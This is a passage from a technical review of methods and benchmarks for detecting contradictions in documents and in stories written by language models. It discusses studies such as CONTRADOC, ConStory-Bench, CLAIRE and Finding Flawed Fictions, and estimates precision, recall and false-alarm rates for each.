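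0.572 + 0.428 × d = 0.628

which gives d ≈ 0.13. On these assumptions, FactTrack detected about one planted contradiction in eight. The estimate is very uncertain, but the true figure is probably far below 63%.

The FactTrack paper attributes the low precision to borderline contradictions and to ambiguity in splitting. Both explanations are plausible, but the main problem may be that a single flag is enough to classify a whole document as contradictory, the same rule that lowered precision in Huang's experiments. If false alarms are independent, an average of 0.85 per document would flag 57% of clean documents. A stricter threshold might have separated clean documents from contradictory ones better, since the highest-scoring flags in the outline experiment were much better than a random sample of flags.

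The direct question was also a weak baseline. The researchers used it because the original study had, but in earlier tests GPT-4 rarely answered yes to that question and found many more contradictions when it had to quote evidence. The published gain in F1 therefore does not establish that splitting a document into facts and tracking them detects contradictions better than reading the document does.

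### Asking for evidence, and asking again

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the stronger comparison in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, although they were not testing FactTrack. They asked GPT-4o whether each *CONTRADOC* document contradicted itself and, if so, to quote the conflicting sentences. With this single question, GPT-4o had a precision of 64.2%, a recall of 76.3% and an F1 of 69.7%. All three scores are higher than FactTrack's, but GPT-4o is also a larger model than GPT-4o-mini.

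Their main interest was the evidence. They use three measures, averaged over the contradictory documents:

- *Evidence hit rate* is the share of documents in which the model quotes every planted sentence.
- *Evidence precision* is the share of the quoted sentences that are planted ones.
- *Evidence recall* is the share of the planted sentences that the model quotes.

A model that quoted the entire document would have a perfect hit rate, so precision is needed too. However, the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, while the dataset counts only the planted one as evidence. A perfect answer that quotes both sentences in a contradiction therefore has an evidence precision of only 50%.

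In their method, redact-and-retry, the model quotes the sentences it considers contradictory, a program deletes them from the document, and the model reads what is left. This repeats until the model finds no more contradictions. In a last call, the model sees all the quoted sentences, without the document, and picks out those that really conflict. In the version the researchers recommend, the model must keep at least one sentence, so this call never changes the verdict from the first reading.

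The table compares this with two other ways of prompting GPT-4o more than once. Self-consistency repeats the question several times and takes the majority verdict. Self-criticism prompts the model to review its first answer and change it if it is not very confident.

| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
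| Self-consistency | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| Self-criticism | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| Redact-and-retry | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |

Redact-and-retry finds the planted sentence slightly more often, but it still flags 40% of the clean documents. Self-criticism would probably be more useful to an editor. Its hit rate is 4.6 points lower than with one question, but it produces almost two thirds fewer false alarms.

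Those false alarms would matter more outside the test, where far fewer than half of all documents may contain contradictions. If one document in ten contained a contradiction, the rates in the table would give a precision of about 18% for the single question and 34% for self-criticism.

Redaction makes more sense for documents with several contradictions. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of contradictory documents to make 224 longer ones, each with two planted sentences. With self-consistency, GPT-4o quoted 39% of the planted sentences, but it quoted both in only 4.6% of the documents. If it had found each one independently, it would have quoted both in about 15%. The model apparently tends to stop after the first contradiction, and deleting that one forces it to look for another. But deletion can also hide a contradiction, because the deleted sentence may be half of a second one.

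### Training a model to consider more sentences

A model can also miss a contradiction because its reasoning leaves out one of the two sentences. In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) noticed that small models reasoning step by step often covered only some of the relevant sentences, and different ones each time. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to refer to more of the document.

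First, the model learned to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an answer had three parts:

R = R_format + R_cover + R_accuracy

R_format checks the layout of the answer. R_cover is the fraction of the document's sentences that the reasoning refers to. R_accuracy rewards a correct "no", and a correct "yes" with the right evidence. It penalizes a correct "yes" with the wrong evidence and gives nothing for a wrong verdict. Another model had created the contradictions in the training documents by inserting, replacing, deleting or swapping text.

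Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning referred to 24.5% of the sentences in a document. With the full reward, it referred to 84.9%. On *CONTRADOC*, accuracy rose from 38.5% for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning to 51.1%. A yes counts as correct here only if the evidence is right too. From the published precision and recall, we can again work out approximate counts:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Contradictions found with evidence | Clean documents flagged | Accuracy |
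|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 45 of 449 | 58 of 442 | 48.1% |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning | 194 of 449 | 292 of 442 | 38.5% |
| After both stages of training | 203 of 449 | 190 of 442 | 51.1% |
| Answering no every time | 0 of 449 | 0 of 442 | 49.6% |

The trained model improves on step-by-step reasoning almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. It found only about nine more contradictions, although the method is meant to stop the model overlooking sentences. The trained model's accuracy is only 1.5 points higher than that of a program that never flags anything.

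The coverage reward contributed a small part of the result. Training with only the other two rewards reached an accuracy of 49.6%, with coverage still at 25%. The model can also raise its coverage without comparing more sentences, because a reference to sentences 4 to 9 counts as covering all six. Chen and colleagues introduced such ranges to keep the reasoning short. The training did make the answers more stable. When the model judged the same document twice, both answers were right or both were wrong 76.2% of the time, up from 59.6%.

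### Comparing every pair of sentences in a story

The most direct test of a plain pairwise check uses a different dataset, from *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025). The researchers planted plot holes in short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. A language model divided each story into three acts, picked a fact from the first act, and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which spreads the contradiction through the later story more naturally than adding one sentence. Human annotators accepted about 70% of the results, which gave 207 stories with a plot hole, and the researchers added 207 unaltered stories.

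A DeBERTa classifier compared every sentence in a story with every other sentence, in both orders. If it found any contradiction, the story counted as flawed, and the highest-scoring pair was its answer for where the flaw was. The classifier had reached 91% accuracy on a standard NLI dataset, but it correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole only 53% of the time.

A stricter score also requires the checker to locate the error. A clean story counts as correct if the checker reports nothing, and a flawed one if it identifies a sentence on each side of the conflict. Half the stories are clean, so a checker that never reports an error scores 0.50. The pairwise check scored 0.04, which means it passed at most 8% of the clean stories. This agrees with the earlier calculations about false alarms, because a story of about 730 words has well over a thousand ordered pairs of sentences. The test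 did not use atomic facts, filters or a language model as the judge, so a more refined pairwise check would do better, but the result is strong evidence against the simplest version.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 when given the whole story, and nine students of English scored 0.68 on 50 of the stories. Sclar and colleagues report that people mostly erred by overlooking details, while models misread the story. For example, models treated a bluff as an inconsistency, miscounted the surviving characters or flagged magic in a fairy tale as an error. On 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.53, while never reporting an error would score 0.51.

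These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 frontier model on either dataset, so the evidence on current models comes from other tasks. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), three open-weight reasoning models had accuracies of only 47.5% to 72.5% at recognising contradictory sets of premises. These models are much smaller than the frontier models, which did far better on the logic puzzles in *LogiConBench*.

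Giving a model too much text at once can also cause it to invent findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find absurd words and phrases, such as "dolphin choir", that the researchers had planted in documents. With large batches of documents, the model found 4 of 144 and invented others in the same style, with page numbers and quotations. The test didn't involve contradictions, but a model checking a whole text for them could make the same error. A program can catch invented quotations by searching the document for them.

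### Contradictions that nobody planted

Planted contradictions may differ from real ones. Li and colleagues note that their automatic insertions do not always resemble the mistakes people make. A model might also identify the planted sentence by its style, without detecting the contradiction, as Xu and colleagues' search method partly did. Testing on real contradictions avoids both problems but requires someone to find them first.

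Wikipedia editors can tag an article as self-contradictory. In *WikiContradiction*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) found 2,321 articles that had carried this tag at some point before March 2020. For the 1,105 articles from which an editor had later removed the tag, they paired a tagged version with a later one as the consistent example. One tagged article gives a record producer's birthplace as Lakewood, Washington, in one sentence and Renton, Washington, in another.

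The tags are probably accurate, since 87% of the people who added them had made more than 1,000 edits. Some cases are still doubtful. For example, two sentences in an article on a pink suit worn by Jacqueline Kennedy can both be true. One says that experts had long debated whether the suit was a real Chanel or a copy, and the other says that several sources thought it was probably a copy.

Hsu and colleagues also note that the tags miss many contradictions, because expert editors have not reviewed every article. The absence of a tag is therefore weak evidence that an article is consistent, and a checker that flags an untagged article may be right. *WikiContradict* (2024), a set of 253 annotated conflicts, draws on the same kind of tag. It started from about 1,200 tagged articles, including some tagged for contradicting another article, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community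 newspaper.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* uses a random sample instead of editors' tags. The researchers took 700 atomic facts from Wikipedia and had a system called CLAIRE search the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent. At least 3.3% of facts therefore conflict with something else in Wikipedia, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. That would be tens of millions of facts, most of them untagged.

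CLAIRE's precision of 52% is almost the same as FactTrack's on *CONTRADOC*, but it is a far better result. Random flags would have a precision of 50% on *CONTRADOC*, where half of the documents are contradictory, but only a few percent on a random sample of Wikipedia facts. Unlike a plain pairwise check, CLAIRE searches several times for each fact and looks up unfamiliar terms and people with the same name.

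The researchers also collected 331 confirmed inconsistencies from Wikipedia, which differ considerably from the planted ones. Numerical conflicts make up 54.7% of them, compared with about 14% of the documents in *CONTRADOC*, and 23.0% are off by one, often in a year. By contrast, the 70-year-old kidney donor in *CONTRADOC* is 25 years over the stated limit. GPT-4's high score on numeric contradictions may therefore not carry over to real ones. The Wikipedia conflicts may also differ from the errors in a single text by a language model, because they come from many human editors and often from different articles.

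On a test set of 478 facts, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge the retrieved passages against each fact, either one at a time or all together. The chance that a system scored a random inconsistent fact above a random consistent one was 72.2% for separate judgments, 73.0% for joint ones and 75.1% for CLAIRE. Judging the passages together therefore made little difference, unlike in the experiments by Song and colleagues. One possible reason is that each fact had only 20 passages, so fewer false alarms could accumulate than when every pair is compared.

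All the systems raised false alarms by confusing people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged rounded numbers, differences between two people's beliefs, and facts from different periods when the splitter had left out the date. These are mostly failures of the first assumption, that splitting preserves the meaning, and the fourth, that the checker can recognise change.

A checker with these faults can still help a person. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain on an average article may be smaller.

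In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a recent frontier model, Claude Opus 5, to look for real conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec, a long document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They looked for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together in some possible situation. For example, one rule is to change nothing in a text except what the user asked for, and another is that code should run without syntax errors. If a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model only to add comments and to reply with nothing but code, the model cannot obey both rules.

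They split the document into 405 rules, which would make more than 80,000 pairs. Instead of comparing every pair, they grouped the rules by topic into 32 sets of 5 to 26 and included the context of each rule. For every conflict, Claude had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could follow both, and show that the context does not resolve the conflict. Two reviewers checked each report:

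| What Claude Opus 5 received | Proof required | Conflicts reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| The whole document, as an agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Claude did worst when it read the whole document, often reporting two passages that seemed to conflict and missing a nearby exception that reconciled them. Splitting and grouping the rules helped it find real conflicts, but only requiring a proof reduced the false alarms to a manageable number. The counts are small, and Xie and colleagues could not measure recall because nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains. Conflicts between rules also differ somewhat from conflicts between facts, because two rules may conflict only in situations that the text never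 mentions. A fact checker could still use the method by requiring its judge to explain why no reading of the surrounding text makes both facts true.

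## Contradictions in stories written by language models

Li, Guo and colleagues introduced the benchmark ConStory-Bench in *Lost in Stories* to find contradictions that language models produce by accident. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

The researchers used o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to turn each story from seven public collections into a writing prompt. Of these prompts, 751 give the model writing the story only a minimal plot. The others give it an opening to continue (432), an outline to expand (422), or a beginning and an ending to connect (395). One prompt asks for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery himself and meets a bull moose.

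The 19 subtypes of error fall into five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. Factual detail, for example, covers appearance, names and quantities.

### How the checker works

ConStory-Checker also uses o4-mini. It works in three steps and saves the results in a standard format:

1. The model reads the story once for each category and extracts passages that are likely to conflict.
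2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions, names the subtype and explains the conflict.

At the rate assumed earlier, a 9,000-word story has about 2,000 atomic facts, so checking every pair would take about 2 million comparisons. ConStory-Checker compares only the passages it has extracted, so it has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm. It also compares the original wording, so no splitter can drop a condition or an attribution.

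The disadvantage is that most of the detection has to happen in the extraction step. The model can only flag a sentence about Elena's green eyes in chapter 4 if it connects it to her brown eyes in chapter 8. The published prompts tell the model to extract both conflicting passages, so the method amounts to checking the whole text once for each of five categories. If the model misses either passage, the pairing step cannot recover it, whereas a complete list of atomic facts would contain both.

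The report format also has room for only two quotations. In one published example, the label on a box of donated books is dated 1983, but a character remembers the donation from middle school. These statements conflict only because she was in middle school in the late 1970s, a third fact that appears only in the checker's explanation.

### The test with planted errors

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors. The last column gives their average:

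| Category | Checker's precision | Checker's recall | Writers' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | 96.0% | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Factual detail | 84.5% | 62.5% | 6.8% |
| Narrative style | 92.1% | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Timeline and plot | 81.6% | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| World-building | 91.2% | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| All | 88.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The checker flagged 622 errors, of which 550 matched planted ones, for an F1 of 0.678. Style errors were the hardest to find, but a change of style is not an internal contradiction. Without style errors, recall rises to 60% and precision stays at 88%.

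The writers did far worse, though the figures published for them are inconsistent. The paper's discussion lists an overall F1 of 0.281 and 171 errors found, while its results table lists an F1 of 0.229 and an average of 138.5 errors found. The higher figures may be those of the better of the two writers.

This is a weak test of what people can do. The writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. Working eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes per story, enough to read about 1,200 words at a normal pace. If the stories were close to the length the benchmark requires, the writers must have skimmed them.

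### Errors per 10,000 words

The main measure is the number of errors divided by the story's length in units of 10,000 words, averaged over all of a system's stories. A selection of the results shows how much they vary:

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
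| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. DOME, which plans with an outline and a memory, made nine times as many errors as GPT-5 in the same length of text.

The highest densities come partly from very short stories. One error in a 1,000-word story is a density of 10 errors per 10,000 words, and the average gives that story as much weight as one of 9,000 words. Dividing LongAlign's total errors by its total words gives only about 1.2 per 10,000. The measure can also make a model that stops early look better than it is. Li, Yang and colleagues, who used the same checker to test ConWriter, therefore consider the story's length when interpreting a low density from a model that writes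 much less than requested.

The word "errors" is also slightly misleading. Wan and Chen found that the released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, and *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the measure the same way. If three characters change eye colour, the code counts one error, not three. This matters little when the checker finds less than one error per story, but a great deal when it finds many.

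A second measure ranks the systems' stories for each prompt by words / (1 + errors). Most stories have no reported errors, so the measure mainly rewards length. It ranks DOME above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although DOME's error density is more than three times as high.

Errors increased roughly in proportion to length, which supports the earlier assumption that the number of pairs grows faster than the number of conflicts. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models also made more errors when given only a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error density of 0.670 on those prompts and 0.387 when continuing an opening. With an opening, some of the facts are already in the prompt, so the model has less to invent and remember.

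### What a recall of 55% implies

If the checker misses errors and also raises false alarms, the true density is

true density = reported density × precision / recall

With the figures from the planted test, the factor is 0.884 / 0.550, or about 1.6. This would raise GPT-5's density from 0.113 to 0.18 and DOME's from 1.033 to 1.66. GPT-5 would make an error in about one story in seven rather than one in eleven. A report that lists no errors is also weak evidence that a single story has no contradictions, since a story with exactly one would pass 45% of the time.

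But the precision figure probably does not carry over to ordinary stories. The planted test had five errors per story, far more than the checker usually reports. It also counted all 72 flags that matched no planted error as false. In the main benchmark, however, the checker flagged 0.27 errors per story written by the same model that wrote the test stories. At that rate, it would raise about 54 flags in 200 stories with no planted errors.

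Most of the 72 flags may therefore be of the same kind as the benchmark's own results, and the test doesn't show how many of them were real. At 55% recall, the reported densities are about right if half of all flags in ordinary stories are real, but the true densities are about 1.8 times as high if nearly all are real.

The recall figure may not carry over either. Planted errors could be easier to find because a model told to create a contradiction tends to state both sides plainly. A date that drifts by one year over thirty chapters is much harder to notice. Some planted errors may also not be contradictions at all, as seems to have happened with the groups of three documents that Gokul and colleagues generated, and these would lower the measured recall. Li, Guo and colleagues do not describe any check that all 1,000 errors were genuine.

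The ranking of systems is more reliable than the densities, because it holds as long as the checker's precision and recall are similar for all systems. A strong model may make subtler errors that the checker misses more often, which would exaggerate the model's lead, but only a very large difference in precision or recall would explain a ninefold gap between GPT-5 and DOME.

### Where the errors occur

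The two conflicting statements are often far apart. The average distance between them is 31.0% of the story's length for errors of geography and 29.7% for dates, compared with 23% to 25% for names, quantities, characters' memories and the rules of the fictional world. In a 9,000-word story, 30% is 2,700 words, so a checker that read the story in separate 1,000-word pieces would miss many of these errors. For shifts of perspective, the average distance is only 4.7%.

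Calculated from the published positions and distances, the later of the two contradictory statements lies on average between 40% and 51% of the way through the story for every type listed except perspective. If both statements were at random places, the average would be 67%. Either models make more of their mistakes in the first half, or the checker misses more of the mistakes in the second half. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

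Li, Guo and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the writing model's own probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Token entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one token all the probability and 1 bit when it splits the probability equally between two. In passages with errors, average entropy was 19% higher than in the whole text for Qwen3-4B (1.28 bits against 1.07) and 12% higher for Qwen3-30B (1.28 against 1.14).

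The researchers conclude that the model is more often uncertain when it makes a mistake, and suggest triggering a check when entropy is high. This may work, but errors occur in sentences with names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. The uncertainty may therefore come from the type of sentence rather than the mistake. A fairer comparison would use correct sentences of the same kind. The researchers also do not report how many errors such a trigger would catch, or how often it would flag correct text.

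### Newer models and a stronger judge

Wan and Chen used 100 of the prompts to test two models from 2026, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge instead of o4-mini. The densities were far higher. When the models wrote 10,000-word stories in a single call, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.2 subtypes of error and 9.3 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, and GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 and 8.0. Mistakes with quantities were the most common subtype for both models.

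These figures do not show that newer models are worse. In the ConWriter experiments, where o4-mini was the judge, stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a density of only 1.07. Those stories could be shorter and came from other prompts, but that probably does not explain a sixfold difference. Correcting for a recall of 55% does not explain it either. The o4-mini checker must miss far more than 45% of natural errors, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro must raise many more false alarms, and probably both are true.

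To test their judge's recall, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of explicitly contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The judge reported all 120 and put 119 in the right category, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. A weaker judge had found 93% of the contradictions in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones.

Its recall is lower on unplanted errors, which are evidently harder to find than explicit planted ones. The researchers checked by hand every error that it reported in 20 stories under two versions of the prompt. Of all the confirmed errors found by either version, one version found about 38% and the other, which they adopted, found about 91%. The two must therefore overlap on about 29%, so the adopted version found roughly three quarters of the errors that the other found. This probably still overestimates its recall, because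 a single judge tends to notice the same conspicuous errors each time.

The judge also overcounts. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge reported six of them as the type of contradiction they were meant to resemble. It reported 19 of the 24 as some type of error, mostly a shift of style that the inserted text had caused. It assigned each real planted contradiction to about four subtypes on average. If it did the same with natural errors, 8 to 9 reported contradictions would correspond to about two distinct ones.

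In very long stories, the judge leaves out some of the contradictions it could report. For an earlier version of Wan and Chen's writing system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so a fivefold increase in length raised the count only 2.5-fold. The researchers therefore have the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

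A pairwise check should catch some of the natural errors. One 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna is about a videotape that harms only people born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961, but chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The model wrote each chapter from a summary, and by chapter 38 the summary gave her birth year as "approximately 1963".

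Another error depends on a few words that a splitter could easily drop. In a fantasy story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3, but in chapter 8 it begins to sing "for the first time" since an earlier event. Without "for the first time", the facts from the three chapters agree.

### Twists, lies and changes of mind

Some apparent contradictions are intentional. A man whose funeral is in chapter 3 may walk into a bar in chapter 20 because he faked his death. A judge that sees only those two facts will flag them, since the explanation is elsewhere in the story. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker does not distinguish surprise endings and delayed information from errors.

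Their own examples suggest that this limitation matters. Of five published detections, a character whose blue eyes turn emerald is a clear case, and the box of donated books is a plausible one. The other three look doubtful:

- A narrator lives under the ruins of an opera house and later describes a night when it was full of life. This could simply be a memory.
- A hitchhiker says that he started "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later that he has been travelling for about six years. The checker reads the first statement as a claim to have travelled for ten years, but both would be true in 1996.
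- A narrator watches his friend collapse and describes the cabin trembling under the friend's grief. The checker calls this a shift from third person to first, although a first-person narrator can describe a cabin.

In another of their examples, a very shy student stands up and boasts to the whole class. Her classmates are astonished, so the story's author evidently knows this is out of character.

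A better prompt could exclude some of these cases. When Wan and Chen trained a small model to write consistent chapters, they told the judge not to count quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules as contradictions. For twists, the judge would also have to look for a passage that reconciles the two statements before calling them a contradiction. A pairwise checker could search the rest of the story for such a passage each time it flags a pair, which is practical because it flags far fewer pairs than it compares. The search can still fail if the story only hints at the explanation.

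### Plot holes in summaries and retellings

The plain pairwise check failed on the planted plot holes in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. In the same paper, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov also looked for plot holes that nobody had planted. They define a continuity error as a statement whose negation follows from everything else that is true in the story, which covers conflicts among any number of statements, not just pairs. Several models summarised 200 fairy tales and retold 207 short stories in a modern setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked both the originals and the models' versions for continuity errors, using a second call to verify each one it found.

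The checker flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. For the retellings, it flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the versions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. The results for the originals make the comparison more informative than a bare error count because they show how often the checker flags stories that are presumably consistent.

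The control also allows a rough correction. This checker classified 74% of the stories in the planted test correctly. If it wrongly flags 14% of consistent stories, it must have flagged about 62% of the flawed ones. The share p of retellings with a real error then satisfies

0.62 × p + 0.14 × (1 − p) = share flagged

This calculation gives about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-4o-mini. It assumes that the checker is as accurate on retellings as on the planted test, which is doubtful. In some of the flaws, animals talk in a modern city without surprising anyone, which a reader might accept as a convention.

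The summaries had a different problem, caused by leaving out events. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon should still be asleep when he chases the prince. A splitter makes the same mistake when it misses Eva's return to the store. A writing system that works from summaries can also create contradictions this way.

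More reasoning rarely helped the models of that time find plot holes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, and its score on the shorter planted stories rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when it could reason at length before answering. On the longer planted stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high cut its score from 0.46 to 0.07. A model that never reported an error would score 0.51. The researchers noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept building on it.

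### What human readers can label

Human labels would settle many of these questions, but they are hard to get for long texts. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), volunteers rated ten books written by language models, averaging 49,000 words each. Agreement between the volunteers was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute this to the subjective task and the length of the books. The volunteers also read only five passages from each book, so they might have read enough to judge fluency but would have missed most contradictions between distant chapters.

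Confirming a reported problem is much easier. For *From Personas to Plot* (2026), the researchers checked 160 editorial comments by two small models against the relevant parts of 20- and 100-page stories and found the comments generally justified. The comments also covered problems other than contradictions, and the check measured precision but not recall, since nobody looked for problems the models had missed.

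Until people have labelled long stories thoroughly, most results will depend on language models as judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that they still find long texts very hard to judge. A practical compromise is to collect reports from several different checkers and have people confirm each one. This would still miss errors that every checker overlooks, but it would miss fewer errors than using a single checker.

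### Reports and other non-fiction

Contradictions in non-fiction have received less attention. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that search the web and write long reports, eight of which also add illustrations, on 100 tasks in areas such as technology and finance. GPT-5.2 looked for factual and logical contradictions within each report and gave it a score out of 100 based on how many it found. The systems' average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4, so every system lost points for contradictions.

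The researchers' own system running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest consistency score, although its overall score was the best of the nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary web search scored 84.0 for consistency. The difference may arise because the system writes one section at a time with access only to the titles, summaries and structure of earlier sections, so it can easily give a figure that contradicts an earlier one. Length could also contribute, because a longer report has more opportunities for contradictions.

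Numbers are a particular weakness. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for the logic of such reports, describes figures that each seem reasonable but that the model never reconciled across sections. A pairwise check can find two different values for the same quantity, but not a total that disagrees with its parts. Reports usually give units and dates with their figures, which should make both kinds of conflict easier to check than in a novel.
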